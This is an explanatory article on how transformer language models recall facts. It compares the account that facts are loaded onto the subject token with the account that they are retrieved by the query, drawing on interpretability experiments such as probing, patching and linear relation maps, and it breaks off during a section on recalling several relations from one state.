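# Do language models load facts onto the subject before the question is known, or retrieve them by query?

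## How does a language model complete a factual sentence?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two openly available models from 2019 and 2021, both correctly continue with "Apple", which owned the Beats Music streaming service. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt to illustrate how such a model gets from a question to its answer. Each model has only the prompt and its weights, the numbers fixed by training, so the link between Beats Music and Apple must be stored in the weights in some form. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained networks to learn how they compute their outputs, try to find where that link is stored and what makes the model use it.

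A fact such as "Beats Music is owned by Apple" has three parts: a subject (Beats Music), a relation (owned by) and an attribute (Apple), which some papers call the object. The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to combine them to produce the attribute. Researchers disagree about when it combines them. On one account, the model loads many facts about Beats Music onto the subject whatever the prompt goes on to ask, and a later step picks out the owner. On the other, the lookup depends on the question.

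### Tokens, hidden states and layers

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rare names take several tokens. For example, GPT-2 splits the name "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we treat the running example as five tokens: "Beats", "Music", "is", "owned", "by".

Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then revises that vector, 48 layers in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J. The vector for one token at one layer is its hidden state. Every layer contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each adds its output to the hidden state:

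x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

x(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that matters little for the argument. Each sublayer only adds to the hidden state, so the final hidden state equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central because it lets researchers break a result into contributions from individual components. What layer 5 adds is also still there at layer 40, unless a later output cancels it.

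After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to score every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2 and GPT-J) and converts the scores into probabilities. It does this at every position in the prompt, but only the prediction at the final position, "by", is for the word that follows the prompt.

### Attention, MLPs and the causal mask

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives every position it can draw on a weight based on how well the current token's "query" vector matches that position's "key" vector. It then adds a weighted mixture of those positions' contents to the current hidden state. A head at "by" can put most of its weight on "Music" and bring over part of the hidden state there. The head applies its own weight matrices to the information it moves, so it can also change that information.

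The MLP applies the same weights at every position and processes each token without access to the others. Any information about Beats Music that affects the prediction at "by" must therefore reach that position through attention.

GPT-style models add a restriction called the causal mask, which lets a token draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. The model enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music was launched in" therefore produce identical hidden states at "Beats" and "Music" in every layer, since the words that differ come afterwards. When the subject comes first, whatever the MLPs add to it is the same for every relation. This follows from the model's design, but experiments can establish whether the vector at "Music" already contains the answer in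 a usable form and how much processing remains for later positions.

In "The owner of Beats Music is", the relation ("owner") comes before the subject, so it could in principle affect what the MLPs write at the subject. BERT, an older type of model that fills in blanks, has no causal mask, so words after the subject can also affect what is computed there. A result about facts in BERT must therefore be retested before it can be applied to GPT-style models.

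### The MLP as a key-value memory

An MLP contains two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the pair as a memory ("feed-forward layer" is another name for the MLP). Without constant terms, they write it as

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of K is a key, a pattern that the MLP compares with the hidden state x. The function f sets negative matches to zero, which gives each key a coefficient. The MLP then multiplies each row of V, called a value, by the coefficient of the corresponding key, and outputs the sum. A key, its coefficient and its value together make up a neuron.

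Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers (GPT-2 XL uses 1,600) and feeds two neurons, A and B. The first number measures how strongly the state represents Beats Music, and the second measures how strongly it represents a question about ownership. Neuron A has the key (1, 0), so its coefficient is the first number. Neuron B has the key (1, 1) and a constant of −4, so its coefficient is zero unless the two numbers add up to more than 4.

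At "Music" the state is (2, 0), because it cannot depend on the later words "owned by". Neuron A gets a coefficient of 2. Neuron B gets 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, which f turns into zero, so the MLP adds only twice A's value vector. Suppose attention has already copied the subject information to "by", so the state there is (2, 3). Neuron A gets 2 again, and neuron B now gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the MLP adds twice A's value vector plus B's. If A's value vector favors several words, such as "Apple", "iPod" and "cloud", while B's favors only "Apple", then the architecture allows both A to supply associations from the subject alone and B to supply an answer that needs the subject and relation together.

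Geva and colleagues (2023) found a real counterpart to Neuron A in layer 20 of GPT-2 XL. It contributes heavily to the hidden state of "Beats Music", and its value vector favors "Technologies", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". They picked out such cases by hand and did not measure how common they are.

The evidence for the key-value reading in general is stronger for keys than for values. In the 2020 study, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and the students found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a passage ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

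The researchers turned each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word matched the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never did. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Values in the lower layers may well hold useful information in a form that does not translate into words. This matters because, in the first account, much of the fact-loading happens in early layers.

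A layer's output combines the activity of many neurons, so it is misleading to picture one neuron per fact. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical passage, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every one of its neurons. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the combined activity of all the neurons in the layer as the key and the whole second matrix as the memory.

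The key-value view remains in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds MLP neurons nearly as interpretable as the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break hidden states into readable parts. Newer models complicate this view. Barez and colleagues note that Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, where two matrices jointly set each coefficient, and that DeepSeek-V3 divides its MLPs into many "experts". The roles of attention and MLPs may also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that Qwen-based models, unlike GPT models, rely more on attention in early layers than on MLPs to recall facts.

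### The positions that matter

Three places in the prompt come up repeatedly. The last subject token is "Music". The relation tokens are "is owned by", since most studies count every word outside the subject as part of the relation. The final position, where the model makes its prediction, is "by", which is also a relation token.

The last subject token matters because, under the causal mask, it is the only token of the name that can draw on the whole name. "Beats" alone could begin many other phrases. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL by letting the final position draw on just one subject token at a time. The model usually kept its prediction when that token was the last one. Otherwise, the prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. There are exceptions. Meng and colleagues found that when the prompt asks who developed "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is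 "Windows".

### Four tools and what they can show

Vocabulary projection, or the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step early, to a hidden state from the middle of the model, to produce a ranking of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *PatchLens*, a teaching tool for non-experts. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, projecting the layer-20 state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The ranking is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concludes that the top-ranked words there are hard to trust.

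A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a hidden state, such as which company owns the subject. If it succeeds on new examples, the state contains information about that property. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review by Yonatan Belinkov, discusses the risk that a powerful probe may compute features the network never uses.

In a knockout experiment, researchers disable part of the model's computation and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. They either stop one position from attending to another or set a sublayer's output to zero. A large fall shows that the prediction depended on the disabled part. Information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer, so Geva and colleagues block several neighboring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

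Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. In the running example, one could run "YouTube is owned by", save the state at "YouTube", and insert it at "Music". If the answer changes from "Apple" to "Google", that state carried enough information to change it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the results need careful interpretation and list causal tracing among the technique's other names. Meng and colleagues' version of causal tracing adds noise to the subject and then restores one clean state at a time.

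Projection and probes only read the hidden state, whereas knockout and patching change it, and this affects how much a result proves. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use". For example, a probe might recover "Apple" from the vector at "Music" merely because Apple and music services often appear together in training text, while the heads that supply the final position pick up something else. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a stricter standard: an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in what the model does. Interventions come closer to meeting that standard, but Barez and colleagues point out that an experiment may identify one real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

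### CounterFact and the facts that studies leave out

Most experiments in this debate use prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test methods for editing facts in a model. Its 21,919 records combine sentence templates from an earlier dataset, ParaRel, with entities from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Each record pairs a subject and relation with the true attribute and a false one. It also includes two paraphrases of the prompt and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true attribute. If the record is about the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, a neighborhood prompt might be about the Louvre, which is also in Paris.

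Researchers who study recall generally keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, reasoning that there is otherwise no recall to trace. Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, so their findings do not cover wrong answers or facts that the model holds but fails to produce. A correct answer also does not imply high confidence. GPT-2 XL correctly completed all 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, but it gave the right token an average probability of only 27%.

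A correct answer may not involve recall. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace, or because the name looks Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, judged that the model probably used such shortcuts on 510 of the 1,209 GPT-2 XL prompts. They also found 365 prompts about subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorized the fact. When they built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, the same interpretability methods gave different results for each, so an average over CounterFact may mix several mechanisms and not describe how the model completes any single prompt.

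## What do the two accounts claim, and where do they disagree?

In both accounts, attention has to carry something about Beats Music from "Music" to "by", and MLPs do much of the retrieving. The accounts differ on which MLPs supply "Apple" and whether those MLPs use the subject alone or the subject and the relation together.

### Enrichment

Meng and colleagues put forward an early version in 2022, as the basis for their method of editing facts. Under their "localized factual association hypothesis", when MLPs in the middle layers receive a hidden state that encodes a subject, they output properties that the model has memorized about it. These outputs accumulate at the last subject token, and attention in the higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

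The account in which facts are loaded onto the subject treats the MLP's second matrix W as a linear memory. If k is the key for a subject and v is the value to return, then Wk ≈ v, and W can satisfy this for many key-value pairs at once. The key represents the subject but not the relation, so the same value vector has to serve every question about that subject.

In 2023, Geva and colleagues described recall as three steps. For "Beats Music is owned by", they are:

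1. Enrichment: MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at "Music".
2. Relation: information from "is owned by" reaches the final position.
3. Extraction: attention heads in the upper layers use that information to draw "Apple" out of the state at "Music".

This version gives the early layers a larger role than Meng and colleagues did. Some of its attention heads also do more than copy, because their weights link subjects to attributes, so part of a fact may be stored in the attention layers. Geva and colleagues also saw MLPs at the final position produce the attribute, but they consider this less common.

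*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) gives the boldest statement of enrichment, though it later complicates the account. It describes the early MLPs as "simultaneously looking up all known facts" about the subject and storing them at its last token. This design would be practical because a sentence opening with "Beats Music" can go on to mention its owner, founders or launch. If the model loads these facts once, at the name, every later token can use them.

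### Query-dependent retrieval

The other account grew out of work on BERT. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They proposed that a handful of MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express each fact. To find them, they scored how much each neuron at the blank contributed to the correct answer. By that point BERT may have combined "Ireland" with "capital", so a neuron there can respond to the pair. A fact's knowledge neurons barely activated on passages that mentioned its subject but had some other word blanked out, which is consistent with the neurons responding to more than the subject.

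In a GPT-style model, the final position takes the place of the blank. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, applied vocabulary projection to that position at each layer as models answered questions about capital cities. "Poland" rose to the top of the ranking first, and some layers later "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it, typically because of an MLP's output. The researchers compare this to a program that prepares an argument, Poland, and then applies a function, get_capital, to it.

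*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) reports that attention heads move the subject, "France", to the final position, where a deep MLP then pushes the prediction toward "Paris". In this account, the state at "France" mainly encodes which country the prompt concerns, for later layers to use. The final position is a sensible place for the lookup because the subject and the relation are both available there, whatever their order, and the model need not load facts irrelevant to the question.

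"Query-dependent" can mean that the lookup depends only on the relation, or that it also depends on the wording. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) argue that it also depends on the wording. They find that, for many facts, different phrasings of the same question draw on different neurons, and that attention helps select among them. Dai and colleagues were unlikely to find this because they kept only the neurons that many phrasings of a fact had in common.

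The terminology can also mislead. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats Dai's and Meng's proposals as two versions of one thesis, because both place facts in MLP weights. It rejects both versions, arguing that MLPs hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and notes that the same attribution method finds neurons for grammatical number, such as the difference between "this" and "these". This objection concerns what it means to store a fact. Dai's and Meng's proposals differ on when "Apple" becomes available to the model, which the objection does not settle.

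### What the causal mask settles

When a prompt begins with the subject s, the causal mask prevents the hidden state at the last subject token from depending on the relation r, which comes later, so we can write this state as h(s).

Relation-agnosticism is therefore not evidence for enrichment, because a state that held only the subject's identity would be just as relation-agnostic as one full of attributes. It also isn't evidence against query-dependent retrieval, which happens at later positions. Three questions remain open.

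One disagreement is whether h(s) holds many of the subject's attributes or mainly its identity. Any state that differs between subjects trivially determines all their attributes, since a large enough lookup table could recover the owner of Beats Music from an arbitrary serial number. A stricter test is whether one simple readout recovers the owner for all subjects, including those not used to build it. If the readout needs a separate entry for each subject, then the facts are in the readout and h(s) serves only as an address.

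The accounts also disagree about where the model joins subject and relation. It could join them in the attention heads that read the subject token, or in MLPs that act after attention has brought them together.

The last question is what happens when the relation comes first, as in "The owner of Beats Music is", and the state at the subject becomes h(r, s). The MLPs might still write the same collection of attributes, or might give the owner more weight. Meng and colleagues allowed for the effect of earlier text on the subject's state by averaging each subject's key over many random openings.

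Word order also complicates comparisons between the two bodies of work. Lv and colleagues' template, "The capital of X is", puts the relation before the subject, as do Merullo and colleagues' questions about capitals, so the subject's state could already favor the capital. Geva and colleagues' example, "Beats Music is owned by", puts the subject first, so the subject's state cannot reflect which relation the prompt will ask about. A difference between two studies may therefore come from their prompts rather than from how models recall facts.

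### The two accounts in symbols

Let a(s, r) be the attribute that answers relation r for subject s. The enrichment account can then take this form:

h(s) = φ(s) + Σᵣ Uᵣ v(a(s, r))

answer = the word that best matches Rᵣ h(s)

Here φ(s) is a vector for the subject's identity and v(a) is a vector for an attribute. The matrix Uᵣ writes the attribute into a subspace reserved for relation r, which one can picture as a block of coordinates. Rᵣ reads only that block. The sum runs over every relation, so only the readout depends on the question.

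Query-dependent retrieval needs only identities as input:

answer = the word that best matches F(φ(s) + φ(r))

F is the nonlinear function that an MLP computes at the final position, and φ(r) is a vector for the relation.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of invented facts that makes a good test case. Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York. Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston.

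Suppose the enriched state has four coordinates: born in Boston, born in New York, worked in Boston, worked in New York. The MLP at the subject then writes:

Jack: (1, 0, 0, 1)

Alice: (0, 1, 1, 0)

The readout for "was born in" takes the first two coordinates. It gets (1, 0) for Jack, which means Boston, and (0, 1) for Alice, which means New York. The readout for "worked in" takes the last two coordinates and gets New York for Jack and Boston for Alice.

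The separate blocks are necessary because if the MLP wrote only the names of associated cities, Jack and Alice would both get "Boston, New York", and no readout could recover who was born where. Projecting a hidden state onto the vocabulary can therefore produce a list of relevant words even when the state doesn't hold the facts that connect those words to the subject.

For the query-dependent version, Huang and colleagues construct an MLP that answers such questions from φ(s) + φ(r). In this example, each combination of person and city gets a neuron. Its key is the person's vector plus the vector of the relation that links the two, and its value favors the city. The MLP squares each match between key and input. (The full construction has further neurons for recovering subjects and relations, which do not change the scores of the cities.) For the input "Jack" plus "was born in", with perpendicular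 vectors of length 1, the neurons respond as follows:

| Neuron's key | City it favors | Match | Match squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack + born | Boston | 2 | 4 |
| Jack + worked | New York | 1 | 1 |
| Alice + born | New York | 1 | 1 |
| Alice + worked | Boston | 0 | 0 |

Boston scores 4 and New York scores 2, so the answer is Boston. Without the squaring, each city would score 2.

No choice of weights in a linear MLP could break the tie for all four questions. In a linear system, Boston's lead over New York is the sum of one number from the person and one from the relation. The lead must be positive for Jack's birthplace and Alice's workplace, and negative for Jack's workplace and Alice's birthplace. But the two leads in each pair add up to the same total, because each pair includes both people and both relations, and that total cannot be both positive and negative.

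The enrichment account also requires the subject and relation to interact. In this account they interact in attention, where the relation determines which part of the subject's state is passed on. So the relation acts on the subject in both accounts, but at different points in the computation.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) builds each subject's vector from its attributes, one for each relation, and gives two ways to select the right one. Either an MLP can select it, or a set of attention heads can, with one head per relation that attends to the subject only when the prompt contains that relation. Evidence that the subject's state contains many attributes would therefore not show that attention selects among them.

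Storage capacity does not settle which account is right either. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that a linear memory consisting of a d-by-d matrix can store roughly d² associations between random vectors of d numbers, because such vectors are nearly perpendicular and interfere little with one another. They also show that a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP can answer every question in an artificial recall task if the number of either attention weights or MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The facts can be stored in the matrices that attention heads apply to the information they move, or in the MLP that follows, and both options need a similar number of parameters, so only experiments on trained models can establish which one they use.

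### Strong, weak and mixed versions

In the strong form of the enrichment account, the subject's state holds, in readable form, every attribute the model can recall, and later components only select and copy from it. In the weak form, the MLPs at the subject add many useful associations, and later heads and MLPs contribute the rest. Geva and colleagues' account falls between the two, because some of the attention heads they describe supply associations of their own.

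In the strong form of query-dependent retrieval, the subject's state does little more than identify the subject, and MLPs at the final position retrieve the answer. The weak form requires only that those MLPs raise the correct answer's score in a way that depends on the question.

Only the strong forms of the two accounts contradict each other, because one model can contain neurons of both kinds, like A and B in the earlier example. Evidence that final-position MLPs matter therefore counts against the strong form of enrichment but not the weak form.

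Several proposals combine both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues argue that models mainly add up independent contributions. For a prompt that asks which country the Colosseum is in, some heads promote words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads, along with MLPs, promote countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gets the highest score because both groups promote it. Some of the heads that attend to the subject promote the same attribute whatever the question, so selection depends less on the question than strong enrichment implies. Adding contributions works well when the two groups have only one word in common. For Jack and Alice, every group promotes both cities, so addition alone gives a tie. Heads that specialize in one kind of attribute could help, but only if they distinguish a birthplace from a workplace.

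Merullo and colleagues' result is also less clear-cut than the comparison with a function suggests. They took the MLP output that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to a state that represented "China", which promoted "Beijing". Since the same vector works for different countries, it cannot contain each country's capital. The link between a country and its capital must come from how the model arranges their vectors, while the MLP supplies a general step from one to the other. This step is also additive, so it would fail on its own for Jack and Alice. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals.

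Lv and colleagues report a different mixture of the two accounts. One of the attention heads that carry "France" to the final position also maps countries to their capitals, so part of the lookup happens during that transfer.

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) find two routes that operate in parallel in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In one, the year changes the state at "Ronaldo" so that it favors the right club, and the relation affects which heads read that state. In the other, the final position attends directly to the year, and MLPs in the upper layers convert it into a preference for a club. The effects of the two routes are roughly additive. The route through the subject exists only because the year comes before the name, and the researchers limit their claims to English prompts in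 that order.

### What the strong versions predict

Some obvious experiments cannot distinguish the accounts. Under both, blocking attention from "by" to "Music" should destroy the answer, since an identity would travel by the same path as an attribute. Replacing the whole state at "Music" with the state at "YouTube" should also produce "Google" under both. More informative tests intervene after attention has read the subject, or disable something that only one account requires. These tests also need controls, because setting an MLP to zero can disrupt processing unrelated to the fact.

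| Test | Strong enrichment | Strong query-dependent retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: set the MLPs at the final position to zero | "Apple" survives, because attention has already delivered it | "Apple" disappears, although the final position still identifies Beats Music |
| Patching: save what attention brings from the subject in "YouTube is owned by" and insert it into "Beats Music was launched in" | The prediction moves toward "Google" | The prediction moves toward 2005, the year YouTube launched |
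| Neuron ablation: silence the neurons that contribute most to "Apple" | The key neurons act at the subject, and other facts about Beats Music suffer too | The key neurons act at the final position, and other facts about Beats Music largely survive |
| Editing: change MLP weights to give Beats Music a new owner | An edit at the last subject token works across phrasings and can spare other facts if they occupy separate subspaces | An edit at the last subject token alters the identity that every lookup uses, so a clean edit must target the final position |

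## Does the subject's vector hold attributes nobody asked for?

If enrichment is right, the hidden state at "Music" holds the owner, founders and launch date of Beats Music before the prompt specifies any of these attributes. Researchers have looked for such attributes by projecting subject states onto the vocabulary and counting related words, and by searching for simple maps from a subject's state to one particular attribute.

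### Counting related words

Geva and colleagues projected the state at the last subject token onto the vocabulary at every layer and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. The attributes rate is the percentage of those tokens that also occur in Wikipedia text about the subject. They retrieved 100 paragraphs per subject and kept those with its exact name in the text or a heading. They removed duplicates, common words and very short tokens, which left about 1,150 candidate tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. If 20 of the top 50 tokens for Beats Music are among its candidates, the rate is 40%.

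In both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the rate at the last subject token rises through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it is much lower at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the final position. Before any layer has acted, the vectors for a name's tokens contain only some of these words. Averaging those vectors gives a rate of 4% in GPT-2 XL and 12% in GPT-J, and the best single token in each name reaches only 19% and 29% on average. The layers therefore add many of the related words, which Geva and colleagues trace mainly to the early MLPs.

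The lists can include several of a subject's attributes. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the list from GPT-J's state at layer 22 has his sport ("football"), league ("NFL"), position ("quarterback") and career status ("retired") near the top.

However, a word that often appears near a subject need not be one of its attributes. GPT-2 XL's top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, they include the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, for whom he played, and the Islanders and Leafs, for whom he did not. A Wikipedia paragraph about Messier might well mention the Islanders as opponents, which would raise the model's score. A state that encoded little more than "North American hockey player" could therefore score well on this measure. Comparing positions does not rule this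 out, because the subject's type is also easiest to infer at its last token. A stricter control would score Messier's tokens against Wikipedia text about another hockey player.

The attribute that the prompt asks for may not be among the top 50 tokens in the projection of the subject's state. Geva and colleagues examined cases in which attention delivered the right answer to the final position, and found that this answer ranked about 1,000th on average in that projection. That is far outside the top 50, though it is still fairly high out of 50,000, and a few very low ranks can distort an average.

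The layer profile is also hard to interpret. Projection uses a readout that the model learned for its last layer, and early layers may encode the same information along other directions. A rising rate could mean that the model is adding attributes, or that it is converting attributes it already has into the output format. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole trend, because the rate starts low and still rises in the last few layers, where projection is more accurate. Their reply is reasonable, but it does not establish at which layer a given attribute first becomes available.

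### Reading a relation with a linear map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested specific relations instead of general relatedness. For "plays the instrument", they looked for a single map that takes the state at "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" and the state at "Carol Jantsch" to "tuba":

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's hidden state at an intermediate layer, and o is the final-layer state from which the model predicts the attribute. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every subject of the relation, and β corrects for W's tendency to underestimate how much o changes. The readouts in the Jack and Alice example were simple maps of this kind, because reading a birthplace meant selecting two of the four coordinates.

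The researchers calculated W from the model instead of training it. For each of eight subjects, they computed the Jacobian J, a table of how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. W is the average of the eight tables, and b is the average of o − Js. They applied the map to new subjects and measured its faithfulness, which is how often its top token matched the model's prediction.

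Their dataset contains 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. Most relations are factual, and the others concern common sense, language and stereotypes. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on a majority of subjects. No linear method they tried exceeded 6% on company CEOs, although GPT-J correctly named 69 of them. The worst failures were on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

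A failure does not prove that the attribute is missing from the state. The state could hold it in a nonlinear form, or averaging eight Jacobians could be a poor way to find the right map. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) calls the Jacobian approximation crude and uses a different probing method, but it too finds that linearity varies with the model, the layer, and the phrasing of the relation. The failures still count against strong enrichment, the claim that the subject's state holds, in readable form, every attribute the model can recall. The CEO result is what one would expect if the state identified the company and a later component supplied the name.

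The successes don't show that a single hidden state holds all these attributes either, because Hernandez and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each relation. Their "attribute lens" gives more direct evidence, since it applies the maps for different relations to the same hidden states. They tested it on the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", about a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton. The maps for sports and universities both gave high scores to attributes at his name, though the prompt mentioned neither topic, but this is only one example.

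The researchers also used the map to edit the subject. They calculated how the state at "Miles Davis" would have to change for the map to produce "guitar", made that change, and let the model continue. On selected relations, this worked about as well as inserting the whole state of another subject that has the desired attribute. The model therefore uses the directions that the map reads, at least for relations where the edit succeeds.

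Hernandez and colleagues estimated each map using prompts that put other examples of the same relation before the subject, such as "LeBron James plays the sport of basketball". Because the causal mask hides only later words from the subject, the model could have inferred from these examples which attribute the prompt would request before it reached the subject's name.

### Are the facts in the vector or in the map?

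Even when the map W predicts attributes correctly, the subject's state may not contain them, because W summarizes everything the model does between that state and its prediction, including the work of later attention heads and MLPs. Suppose the state at "Miles Davis" contains only his identity, and an attention head's matrix converts that identity into "trumpet". The same matrix could convert Carol Jantsch's identity into "tuba". Since multiplying by a matrix is linear, the Jacobian would capture these pairs and the map would succeed on subjects outside the eight examples, even though the attributes were in the head's weights and not in the subjects' states. Nichani and colleagues proved that one matrix can store a great many such pairs.

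Hernandez and colleagues also applied their method to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had processed it, and it did poorly. So the early layers do something essential. But when a name has several tokens, part of that work is combining them, which would be necessary even if the resulting vector only identified the subject.

A better test is to train a probe on some subjects' states, without using the model's weights, and apply it to the states of other subjects. The probe can identify Carol Jantsch's instrument only if her state shares something with those of other tuba players.

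*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* trained a small model on invented facts and then froze its MLP. It then replaced the subjects' vectors with ones suited to a new set of facts, and the frozen MLP gave the new answers. In that model, the vectors held the facts, and the MLP had learned a general way to select among them.

### Which sport does an athlete play?

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, chosen because the model gave each one's correct sport a probability above 50%. Athletes are useful because neither a first name nor a surname is usually enough to identify the sport. For example, you couldn't infer which sport a "Michael Duncan" plays from the fact that Michael Jordan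 and Tim Duncan both played basketball.

The team found that layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of an athlete's name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a state from which a linear readout can recover the sport. Attention heads at the final position, including an important one in layer 16, later read the sport from the name's last token. A probe built from that head's weights classified 98% of the athletes correctly at layer 16 and already about 90% at layer 6.

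This probe comes from the model's weights, so it could itself contain some of the facts. But the Google DeepMind team also trained probes on 80% of the two-token names and tested them on the remaining 20%. Before the lookup, when the state held little more than the combined tokens, these probes were right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy then rose across MLPs 2 to 6, so the MLPs add information about the sport that the probes could not extract from the combined tokens alone. This is good evidence that the vector holds the attribute for this relation.

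The original prompts began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, which hinted that the answer would be a sport. When the researchers removed this example and gave the model only an athlete's name, the probe from the layer-16 head lost little accuracy. The model looks up an athlete's sport even when nothing in the prompt suggests that the sport will be needed.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, instead tested how well the relation can be predicted from the information that attention takes from the subject. They trained probes to tell which of five relations a passage expressed, using what each attention head contributes just before the model names the answer. The probes were right about 90% of the time with contributions from all tokens, but only about 65% of the time with those from the last subject token, even though the passage,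 with the names blanked out, came before the subject in the prompt. Guessing would give 20%, but part of the gap between 20% and 65% may come from the subject's type, since people and rivers take part in different relations.

### What the neurons did not explain

The Google DeepMind team also tried to work out how neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 perform the lookup, but believes it mostly failed. The simplest hypothesis was that certain neurons detect a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and output every fact the model has stored about that person. If so, the same neurons should matter for all of the person's facts.

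To test this, the researchers found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", they replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its average across athletes, and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact barely predicted its effect on another. Only one pair of facts showed even a moderate correlation, the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics. This is evidence against the idea that one set of neurons supplies all the facts together. It is compatible with enrichment, because different neurons could write different attributes into the same state. The experiment covered only one athlete.

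The team also considered whether the early MLPs turn each name into a distinctive code, which later MLPs then look up. If a strict version of this were true, the sport would be unreadable at first and then appear suddenly. But the accuracy of reading the sport improved fairly smoothly across layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. One neuron in layer 5 responded mainly to baseball players, and disabling it made the model worse at predicting their sport. It also fired on seemingly unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links". The rest of the lookup involved many neurons across several layers, and the team could not explain how they work together.

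### Several relations from the same state

Sport is a convenient relation to study because many athletes play each sport, and it is often the main thing people know about an athlete. Other attributes may be harder to find in the subject's vector.

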